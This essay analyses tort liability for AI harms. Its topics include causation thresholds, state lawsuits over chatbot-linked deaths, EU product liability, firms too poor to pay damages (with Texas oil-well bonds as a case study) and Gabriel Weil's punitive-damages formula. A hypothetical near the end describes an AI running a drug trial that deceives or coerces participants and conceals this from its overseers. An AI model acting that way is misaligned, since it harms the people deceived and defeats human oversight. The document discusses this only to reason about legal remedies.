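The 50 per cent threshold can make damages very different from the harm a developer causes. Suppose 100 people suffer similar harms, each worth $1 million, and some of the harms would have happened anyway. Experts can estimate how many the developer caused but not which ones.

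If the developer caused 40 of the 100 claimants' losses, each claimant has a 40 per cent chance of being one of its victims, so all 100 lose their cases. If it caused 60, each has a 60 per cent chance, so all 100 win. Under proportional liability, a court would instead award each claimant the loss multiplied by the probability that the developer caused it.

| | Developer caused 40 | Developer caused 60 |
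|---|---|---|
| Harm it caused | $40 million | $60 million |
| Damages under the 50 per cent threshold | $0 | $100 million |
| Damages under proportional liability | $40 million | $60 million |

The threshold also distorts the reward for preventing harm. The developer that caused 40 harms would save nothing in damages by preventing all of them. The one that caused 60 would save $100 million by preventing 20, because it would then have caused exactly half of the remaining 80 harms, and no claimant could show that the developer was more likely than not responsible. After that, it has no reason to prevent the other 40. The threshold acts as a pass mark, much as professional custom does in medicine.

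Developers may face the least liability for harming the people most at risk. Suppose that among users with no history of mental illness, 10 would have come to harm anyway and a defective chatbot adds 15 more. Among users with a long history, 90 would have come to harm anyway and the chatbot adds 60. The chatbot caused 60 per cent of the harm in the first group and 40 per cent in the second. If each plaintiff must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the harm, the developer pays for all 25 harms in the first group and none of the 150 in the second, although the chatbot caused four times as many harms in the second.

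Real cases are less stark because a jury sees evidence about one person, and a transcript can move the probability of causation far from the average. A transcript that shows a chatbot talking someone out of confiding in their parents is much better evidence than any statistic.

Proportional liability corrects the incentive, but it has drawbacks. Developers must pay people they did not harm, while the people they did harm receive less than their full losses. It also requires an estimate of the developer's share, which the other side will dispute. If the share is small, proportional liability invites a very large number of small claims. American courts use a version of it mainly in medicine, where many states let a patient recover damages for a lost chance of survival when a doctor was slow to diagnose a disease.

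### Unknown culprits and obvious faults

Sometimes a victim can prove what kind of product did the harm, but not who made it. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California faced this problem with DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. By then the daughters often could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court adopted a rule called market-share liability, which made each manufacturer pay according to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question.

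The families suing over chatbot deaths know which chatbot was involved, so they don't need market-share liability, the rule some courts used to divide damages among makers of the drug DES according to their sales. The rule might help the victim of a fraud or cyberattack that used an unidentified AI model. But the DES makers sold the same drug, while AI models differ greatly in how easily criminals can misuse them. If courts ignored those differences, a firm with half the market would pay half the damages however hard its models were to misuse. Suppose such a firm caused $50 million of the $100 million in total harm, and then halved the harm it caused. Its bill would fall from $50 million to $37.5 million, so it would save only $12.5 million by preventing $25 million of harm.

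Courts can also infer fault from the circumstances. The law professor Anat Lior gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the car without examining its software. This kind of inference helps with accidents that rarely happen unless someone is at fault. But people died by suicide long before chatbots existed, so a suicide alone does not show that the chatbot was defective or that it made a difference.

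### The states' suits

State governments have found a way to avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company and Altman personally of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, encouraging suicides, weakening critical thinking and making children dependent on it. Florida prosecutors have separately opened a criminal investigation into the Florida State shooting after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

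On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without foundation that its products were safe. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they cite the break-in at Hugging Face, the subject of California's separate case.

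A state that alleges deception generally has to prove that the company misled the public, not that a particular teenager would otherwise be alive. That makes the case much easier to win, but it also means that what the company pays depends less on the harm it did. As with California's suit, a developer could also protect itself by promising less.

Payouts could still be large. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026, which ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users and wants rules that cover all AI companies.

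### The safeguards that followed

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of improvements it wanted to make to its safeguards, including better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, a law firm's guide, reports that OpenAI later announced parental controls and alerts for signs that a teenager was in distress. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was also citing break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, introduced that August with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Character.AI announced in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

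These changes fit the theory that liability makes companies safer, but the order of events proves little. OpenAI can't have devised its plans in a day, so it had presumably begun some of the work before the suit. The deaths also brought bad publicity and the threat of new laws. Seven states introduced chatbot bills in 2025, and the *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, credits them to cases like Garcia's. If that is right, the lawsuits may have worked partly by encouraging regulation.

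The order of events also counts slightly against liability. In theory, a developer should learn from lawsuits against its competitors. Garcia sued Character.AI six months before Adam Raine died, but OpenAI announced the safeguards described here only after it was sued itself.

A new safeguard doesn't necessarily save lives, either. According to Fortune, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October 2026 that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended. Companies can easily show parental controls and break reminders to a judge or a journalist. But the plaintiffs also complain about subtler things, such as a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user and imitating human affection, and outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a company has fixed those.

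Even so, tort liability let both boys' parents sue without waiting for legislators to think of the danger. The metric-based rules in SB 53 took effect only after the boys had died, and neither death would have come near the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

California has since adopted a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These referral counts can reveal little about how well a chatbot treats its users. If OpenAI's account is correct, ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so by that measure it would appear to have handled his conversations unusually responsibly.

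### Europe eases the burden of proof

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive with problems like these in mind, and the new version applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether the software runs on a phone or a company's servers, and so settles the question Conway had to decide. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business. Liability is strict, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury.

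Under the directive, claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but someone who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

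Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. If technical complexity would still make the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Disclosure could help a family like the Raines, because OpenAI knows far more than they do about how it designed and tested ChatGPT. A court might also accept that suicide is a typical result of a chatbot that encourages suicidal thinking. OpenAI could still try to rebut the presumption with evidence of earlier illness. The change may matter most in countries such as Germany, where courts normally require near certainty that one thing caused another.

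Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. It also does not treat information as a product, so the same argument about design and content that arose in Garcia's case could arise under the directive.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made negligence cases easier to prove and so covered some of those other harms. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a developer's fault had caused what its AI system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Several American bills would also make AI harms easier to prove.

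### Harms without a claimant

Easier proof does not help when there is no defendant or no one able to sue. Political harm is an example. Suppose AI-written messages changed one vote in a hundred and swung a national election. Every citizen would be affected, but courts compensate people for their own injuries, and no voter could show a personal loss. No one could rerun the election without the messages to see who would have won, either.

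The link between racing among developers and any resulting harm is too indirect for liability. Weil considers a leading AI company that publishes details of its model and training. A weaker rival uses them to catch up, another leading company hurries in response, and its rushed model hurts someone. A victim who blamed the first company would have to prove that the rival used the details, that they helped it catch up, that this made the other company hurry, and that the hurry caused the accident. Even if each of these is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the first company liable.

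Safety research poses a different problem, because the harm comes from research that nobody did. Economists call such research a public good, since rivals can copy a new technique and liability does not reward its inventor for the harm they avoid by using it. Suppose a technique would cost $50 million to develop and would prevent $30 million of harm by its inventor's models and $500 million by everyone else's. A company liable for all the harm its own models cause would save only $30 million, so it would not develop the technique. The victims of the other $500 million of harm could not sue that company, since it had no duty to invent the technique.

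Governments can often refuse to be sued. American soldiers, for example, cannot sue for negligent treatment in military hospitals. Weil adds that even if a government gave up its immunity, damages would not influence officials much, because they respond more to political pressure than to cost. Liability would therefore be much weaker if governments took over the leading AI companies, and it already does little to restrain how officials use AI.

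Tort liability is harder to enforce across borders. Mathias Habib's family sued in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. If a developer moved to a country with weak liability law, foreign victims could sue it in their own countries, but they might be unable to enforce a judgment because the company had no assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's awards.

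### The least traceable harm gets the least attention

When some harms are easier to prove than others, multitask distortion occurs again, with provability playing the role of a test score. The hypothetical developer from the start of this comparison shows how strong the effect can be. Here, e₁ is now work that prevents harms a victim can easily trace, and e₂ is work that prevents harms that are hard to trace. As before, outsiders gain 2 from each unit of e₁ and 4 from each unit of e₂, customers pay the firm 2 for each unit of either, and the two kinds of work compete for the same people (γ = 0.5).

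Suppose that victims recover 90 per cent of traceable harm and 10 per cent of the rest. The firm's gain from a unit of e₁ is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and its gain from a unit of e₂ is 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4. It chooses its efforts so that

3.8 = e₁ + 0.5e₂
2.4 = e₂ + 0.5e₁

which gives e₁ = 3.47 and e₂ = 0.67.

| Liability | e₁ | e₂ | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.33 | 10.67 |
| Victims recover 90% of traceable harm, 10% of the rest | 3.47 | 0.67 | 10.48 |
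| The same, with all damages doubled | 5.60 | 0 | 6.72 |
| Victims recover 90% of traceable harm, 50% of the rest | 2.40 | 2.80 | 16.24 |

Liability halves the work done on hard-to-trace harms and leaves society slightly worse off than with no liability. Doubling the damages makes things much worse, because most of the extra money goes to victims who could already prove their cases. These results again depend on γ. If the two kinds of work did not compete, the same uneven liability would raise net value from 16 to 19.5.

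When the two do compete, making the difficult cases easier to prove helps far more. If victims recovered half of the hard-to-trace harm instead of a tenth, the firm would do four times as much to prevent it, and net value would rise to 16.24. The EU's presumptions could have a similar effect for injuries that a person can sue over, but not for a swung election or a race between developers, where there is no claim to prove.

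## Texas oil drillers, AI developers and firms that cannot pay

A family that proves a company caused a death still has to collect the damages. Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, went bankrupt two years after Megan Garcia sued it, with a $20 million bid for the business. Anyone with an unpaid claim must now share what is left with the other creditors. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are smaller than the damages it could owe. This hurts victims and makes accidents more likely, because a firm that cannot lose more than it has will take less care.

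### Why the firm skips the precaution

An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell (1986) worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Consider an invented AI developer with $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $300 million would halve that chance. The expected savings are

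for society: 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million
for the firm: 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million.

Society would gain $200 million from the precaution after paying for it, but the firm would lose $250 million, so the firm doesn't take it. The firm would need assets of at least $60 billion to break even on the precaution.

The firm also takes on projects that are too risky. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $100 million in damages. It would therefore go ahead with a system that earned it $200 million, even though the expected harm is five times that.

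Halving the chance of a disaster saves the firm something, but making the disaster smaller may save it nothing. Suppose a shutdown system would limit the damage to $40 billion. That is worth $600 million to society, but the firm would pay nothing for it because it loses its $10 billion either way. A filter that removed a separate 1 per cent chance of a $5 billion accident would be worth only $50 million to society, but the firm would pay up to that amount for it. If the same engineers could build either system, the firm has a reason to assign them to preventing accidents it could survive, because it bears only the first $10 billion of any loss.

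Negligence does better than strict liability here, which reverses the usual ranking. Reasonable care removes a firm's whole expected bill under negligence, but only half of it under strict liability. If a court would require the $300 million precaution, a firm with $30 billion would take it, because skipping it would mean a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Under strict liability, the firm would need $60 billion before the precaution was worth taking. But negligence works only if the court knows about the precaution, and a firm with $10 billion would still skip it.

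Such a firm will not insure itself voluntarily either. Full cover for the $100 billion accident would cost $1 billion at a fair price, ten times what the firm expects to lose without it. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that strangers would otherwise bear. Shavell found that a risk-neutral firm in this position never buys cover, and that a risk-averse firm buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

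### The Texas bonds

Oil and gas drilling in Texas is a good test of the theory because the industry has thousands of small firms and can do expensive damage. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with cement to keep oil and salt water out of groundwater. If the operator dissolves first, the state is left to plug the "orphan" well. Fines have little effect on a firm with no money. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015) cites a review that found Texas had collected only a third of the $5.2 million in fines it imposed in 2001 and 2002, most often because the company had gone out of business and had no assets.

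Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds in 1991, but a firm with a clean four-year record could pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee" instead, and most did. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. A producer could deposit its own money, but 97 per cent of those with bonds got an insurer or bank to promise to pay the state if the producer failed and left pollution or unplugged wells behind. The insurer could then pursue the producer for the money, which it could not do under an ordinary liability policy.

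The bond was $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to ten wells. Insurers typically charged 1 to 2.5 per cent of the bond's value a year, but sometimes more than 15 per cent for a firm with weak finances or a bad safety record. A firm with a $25,000 bond might pay $500 a year at 2 per cent or $3,750 at 15 per cent, and an insurer might also demand collateral from the riskier firm. Even these small sums could matter to the many Texas producers that were tiny.

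Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the 2001 law. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first registered, which was unrelated to how safe or rich it was. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that had to post a bond with similar firms that did not yet have to.

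The requirement pushed about 5 to 7 per cent of producers out of the industry, on top of the 10 per cent or so that would have left that year anyway. According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, 28 per cent of the smallest fifth of firms left that year, up from 16.5 per cent the year before. About 7 per cent of the largest fifth left in each year. The smaller firms that stayed cut their output by about 5 per cent.

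Insurers seem to have driven out many of the riskier firms. In the dissertation version of the study, Boomhower found that 22 per cent of the firms that left would have needed more than twice their annual revenue to plug all their wells, compared with 9.5 per cent of those that stayed. The firms that left had also broken environmental rules 42 per cent more often per well. Most of their leases went to other operators, so Texas did not lose much oil production.

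| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells left by departing firms | From about 16 a month to about 3 |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down 22 to 24 per cent |
| Blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69 per cent, or 51 per cent when compared with Louisiana |

The fall in orphan wells is the most convincing of these results, because it came just when departing firms had to have bonds, and preventing orphan wells was the law's main purpose. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, which also fits the theory. Both results come from comparisons before and after the law, because such events are too rare to compare month by month. However, Boomhower checked every other rule that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found almost nothing that could explain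 the results.

The fall in blowouts looks too large for the bonds to explain. According to Boomhower's dissertation, the small firms that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas had about 40 per cent of its blowouts before the law. Even if those firms had stopped having blowouts entirely, the total would have fallen by only about 40 per cent, less than either estimate in the table. Large producers, which the law barely affected in other ways, must have had fewer blowouts too, so something besides the bonds probably contributed to the fall.

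The bonds were also small compared with the damage. A firm with 99 wells could cover them all with one $50,000 bond, or about $505 a well, while plugging a well now typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds had covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 84 per cent of bonds linked to wells on federal land, where different rules apply, were probably too low to pay for reclaiming the sites. The Texas bonds changed behaviour despite being so small, which suggests that the insurer's judgement of each firm mattered at least as much as the money at stake.

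### Moving the danger to a poorer firm

A rich firm can escape liability by passing its risks to a poor one. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent of wells changed operators in a typical year. Wells with little revenue left changed operators most often, and the buyer was usually smaller than the seller.

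Selling old wells to small firms may be efficient, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well running profitably. But NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had been transferred were 5 percentage points less likely than other idle wells to have been plugged five years later. Wells that ended up with small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged. Texas's bond requirement did not stop large companies from passing clean-up costs to firms that might never pay them.

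A company can similarly limit its liability, without selling anything, by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary. As a shareholder, the parent usually loses only what it invested if damages exceed the subsidiary's assets. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) tested whether this protection makes subsidiaries pollute more.

Akey and Appel's test relied on a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, about who pays to clean up toxic sites under the federal Superfund law. Some regional appeals courts had held a parent company liable if it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in some regions but changed little in others, where courts already applied a narrow rule. Akey and Appel could therefore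 compare plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in different regions.

Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than other plants, without producing more goods or employing more people. They cut back by 15 to 17 per cent on production changes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, did not change. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay.

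The study is good evidence that liability had been making these plants safer, since pollution rose when liability weakened. Doctors responded much less to changes in their liability, perhaps because most of them carry insurance that pays the whole award. The effect on pollution is modest, but the court changed only one part of the law, and subsidiaries themselves remained liable.

AI companies can use the same structures. A developer could release its riskiest products through a subsidiary with little money, or license a model to a start-up that sells it to the public. Garcia had good reason to sue Google as well as Character.AI, because Google could pay.

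### What an AI developer could pay

The largest AI developers have far more money than a Texas driller. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed its finances in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Fortune reported from a later filing that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million.

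The $131 billion is seven times BP's settlement with the US government over the Deepwater Horizon. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, it would cover damages for about 13,000 deaths. On paper, Anthropic could pay for the $100 billion accident in the worked example, and has more than the $60 billion at which the precaution becomes worth buying. It is not judgment-proof for most accidents that people can readily imagine.

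But Anthropic has promised to spend much more than it has. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If an accident bankrupted the company, its suppliers would claim alongside the victims. Suppose the harm was $100 billion and the suppliers, after reselling the computing power, could still prove losses of $200 billion. If $131 billion were divided proportionally among $300 billion of claims, the victims would get about $44 billion. Anthropic also raised the money to spend it, so it may be gone by the time an accident happens.

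A firm has an incentive to avoid such a bankruptcy even if victims would recover little, because its shareholders would lose everything however the creditors divided the remaining assets. The prospect of losing the value of their shares deters them, and that value reflects expected future profits as well as cash in the bank. A company that has raised $141 billion presumably has shares worth much more than that, so the biggest developers may have a stronger incentive to avoid a catastrophe than their cash suggests. But the incentive stops growing once the harm is large enough to wipe out the shares, and no company could pay for the very largest harms. Weil's proposal for punitive damages is meant to address this problem.

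Insurance adds little at present. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI liabilities. Such exclusions matter most to ordinary businesses that use AI, because their general liability policies may no longer cover harm the AI causes.

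Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a catastrophe could cost more than insurers are able to cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers adds that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses with no upper limit, and those parties could compete with accident victims for the same money.

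The filing also says that extra safety testing could weaken Anthropic's competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company bears that burden now and with certainty, while part of the benefit of testing goes to people it might never be able to compensate.

Start-ups are much closer to the Texas drillers. A start-up with $50 million could pay for five deaths at $10 million each. If it might cause an accident with $1 billion of harm, it saves only 5 cents for every dollar of expected harm that it prevents by making the accident less likely. Many start-ups also expect to fail unless they grow quickly, so their owners may have little to lose from a dangerous shortcut. Most start-ups cannot do much damage by themselves, because they build products on another company's model, and the developer of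 that model may be able to pay. A small firm is more worrying if it trains a highly capable model of its own or removes the safeguards from someone else's.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, range from university groups to companies as rich as Meta, so their ability to pay damages varies widely. Even the richest cannot monitor a model's use, withdraw it or fix it once they have published it, and the harm it might do keeps growing as more people adapt it. They may also earn nothing from a copy that causes an accident. A rich company that faced full liability for every copy might stop publishing its models, leaving open-weight development to those with less to lose, including some in countries where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

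### Making firms able to pay

The simplest remedy is to bar firms from a dangerous activity unless they have a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) shows that this can help by excluding the firms with the weakest incentives, but it does not make the remaining firms more careful. It also excludes some firms that ought to operate. In an example from Shavell's 1986 article, a chemical plant might do several million dollars of harm, but so rarely that the expected harm is only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who were willing and able to pay the $100,000, so the best minimum is always lower than the harm a firm could do. An AI developer could also meet the minimum on the day it released a model and spend the money on computing power a month later, unless the law made it set the money aside.

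Compulsory insurance lets a firm pay for the expected harm even if it could not pay for the worst case. Suppose the developer with $10 billion had to buy $60 billion of cover. Taking the precaution would cut the fair premium from $600 million to $300 million. Together with the $50 million that the precaution already saves the firm, the total saving would be $350 million. The precaution costs $300 million, so the firm would take it.

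This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, the firm will still skip the precaution, and full cover would leave the firm with nothing at stake. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can be worse than an asset requirement when insurers cannot observe care. Compulsory insurance would still discourage some dangerous projects, since a developer facing a $600 million premium would not build a system that earned only $200 million.

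Insurers in Texas could look up a driller's record and count its wells. They would find it much harder to judge how carefully an AI company trains and monitors its models, and Anthropic says in its filing that the losses could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity. The developer in the example could not buy the $60 billion of cover it would need today, which is 200 times the amount reported for OpenAI. Nuclear operators face a similar shortage and pool their insurance, but a government that required that much cover from AI developers now would in effect ban them.

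A modest bond might be more practical. It would give an outsider with money at stake a reason to examine a developer before it released a model, although it would not make the developer pay for a catastrophe. A bond worked in Texas even though it was far too small. But insurers there could use their long experience of failed drillers to price bonds. An AI insurer would have few accidents to learn from and might charge small firms more just because they were small.

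Making parent companies and investors liable should work best when they have their own money and influence over the company. Akey and Appel's results suggest that parent companies do respond to liability. A large technology company that finances an AI developer, sells it computing power and has access to its models could demand better precautions. A pension fund with a tiny shareholding lacks that influence and would probably just sell its shares. The case for making lenders liable is doubtful. Shavell cites work by Rohan Pitchford in which liable lenders charge more for loans, leaving the borrower with less to lose.

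Other remedies do not depend on the firm's wealth. A regulator that knows about the $300 million precaution can order the firm to take it, and the threat of prison might deter managers who would risk their company's assets. Neither remedy makes the firm pay for the harm that remains, so the firm may still build too many dangerous systems.

### Do these remedies favour large companies?

Any remedy that requires money is easier for a rich firm to satisfy. A law requiring each AI developer to set aside $1 billion would tie up less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's cash but exclude nearly every start-up and university. The Texas evidence supports this concern, since the smallest drillers left the industry in large numbers and most of their production went to bigger firms. At the time, local newspapers carried warnings that the Texas rule would put thousands of honest "Mom and Pop operators" out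 of business.

Some of those firms had survived only because other people bore the cost of their accidents, and a firm has no right to such a subsidy. Boomhower also points out that the subsidy distorts the size of firms, because they can avoid liability by staying small. The dissertation cites Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who argued that small firms multiplied in dangerous American industries during the 1970s as courts became stricter about slow-acting hazards such as carcinogens. Without bonds or something like them, stricter liability for AI could likewise shift dangerous work to firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

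The objection is stronger for AI than for oil in one respect. Texas lost little when a driller left, because another firm could pump the same oil. A small AI company might have a new idea, such as a better way to make models safe, and competition from it may be worth more than competition from another oil producer. Large developers also stand to gain from rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow. Their wealth does not guarantee that they will be careful, as BP showed.

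Much therefore depends on which firms a requirement covers. If it applied only to developers whose models could do more harm than they could pay for, most start-ups would be exempt, and any small firm it did cover would be the kind that liability controls least. But a government would first have to decide which models are that dangerous, probably by using training compute or test scores.

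## Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages on uninsurable AI risk

Bonds, insurance and liable parent companies can all increase what victims can collect, but some harms would be too large for any of them to cover. If an AI system killed a million people, damages of $10 million per death would total $10 trillion, about 76 times the cash that Anthropic had on hand in October 2026. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. In Noema, Weil suggests that courts instead use punitive damages to charge developers for such catastrophes before they happen, whenever an AI system does a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

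### When liability covers only what a firm can pay for

The example of the invented developer shows what can go wrong without such a charge. Here e₁ is now work that prevents harm the firm could pay for, and e₂ is work that prevents catastrophes. Ordinary liability rewards only e₁, so compensable harm becomes the metric. As with the reward for test scores, the firm gains 4 from e₁ and 2 from e₂. If the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers (γ = 0.5), the firm does nothing to prevent catastrophes, and net value falls from 10.67 to 8.

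The result reverses if each kind of work makes the other cheaper. With γ = −0.5, the firm chooses its efforts so that

4 = e₁ − 0.5e₂
2 = e₂ − 0.5e₁

which gives e₁ = 6.67 and e₂ = 5.33. The firm now does more to prevent catastrophes than the 4 units it would do with no liability, although nobody pays it to.

| Net value | γ = 0.5 | γ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 10.67 | 32 |
| Liability for compensable harm only | 8 | 40 |
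| Liability for all harm | 18.67 | 50.67 |

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues for something like the right-hand column. Better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring prevent ordinary losses and make a catastrophe less likely. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved weakened safeguards and breached containment, the same failures that the gravest scenarios would involve.

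That argument is persuasive about containment, but many lawsuits against developers concern harms that have little to do with containment. Training a chatbot not to flatter a distressed teenager does not make a sandbox more secure, and the two tasks may well compete for staff. Even when γ is −0.5, liability for compensable harm leaves about a fifth of the possible value unrealized, so Weil's remedy could add value in both columns.

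### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining instead of telling its human overseers. Some of the participants fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will pursue a goal by means its developer did not want, but it hurt only a few people, perhaps because its goal was limited to this one trial or because it was bad at planning ahead. The developer could not have been confident when it released the system that the harm would be so limited. Weil would therefore make the developer pay for the participants' injuries and also for the risk that the same kind of failure would end in a catastrophe.

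The usual economic case for punitive damages concerns harm that has already happened. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability for harm it caused. Total damages should then equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay for it. For example, if a factory's leaks each do $1 million of harm and the neighbours can trace one leak in four, the court should award $4 million for each traced leak, so that the factory pays an average of $1 million per leak.

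This rule cannot work for a catastrophe that nobody could compensate, because the chance of paying is zero however much the damages are multiplied. Weil would therefore impose the charge when a developer causes a smaller harm. He argues that this serves the same purpose, since compensatory damages alone would deter the developer too little. Unlike the factory, which pays extra for harm it caused, Weil's developer would pay for harm that nobody has suffered. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) describes this as a way to "pull forward" the expected liability into cases where a court can still collect.

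### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each claimant should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. To find it, multiply the harm from each possible catastrophe by its probability and add up the results.
- CP is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
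- CT is the total compensable harm from the developer's conduct, so CP/CT is the claimant's share of it.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the claimant's injury, or how far the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions reduce that injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

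Suppose that releasing a system created a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $80 quadrillion, so N is $80 billion. The system then injures claimant A, who suffers 20 per cent of the compensable harm, and a group of claimants B, who suffer the other 80 per cent. A's injury closely resembles the feared catastrophe and has an elasticity of 1. The injuries to B have an elasticity of 0.375. The average, weighted by harm, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, and the awards are

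A: $80 billion × 0.2 × (1 / 0.5) = $32 billion
B: $80 billion × 0.8 × (0.375 / 0.5) = $48 billion.

The two awards add up to N, as Weil intends, but only because the average is weighted by harm. If the compensable harm is $10 million, A receives 16,000 times the compensation for the injury and B receives 6,000 times. So the developer has more than twice as much reason to avoid a dollar of harm like A's as a dollar of harm like B's.

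If the developer is certain to face such a case, it has a strong reason to prevent extinction, because halving the risk would save it $40 billion. Smaller catastrophes add little to the damages. Weil's example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, from AXRP's April 2024 podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, would raise N by only $1 billion.

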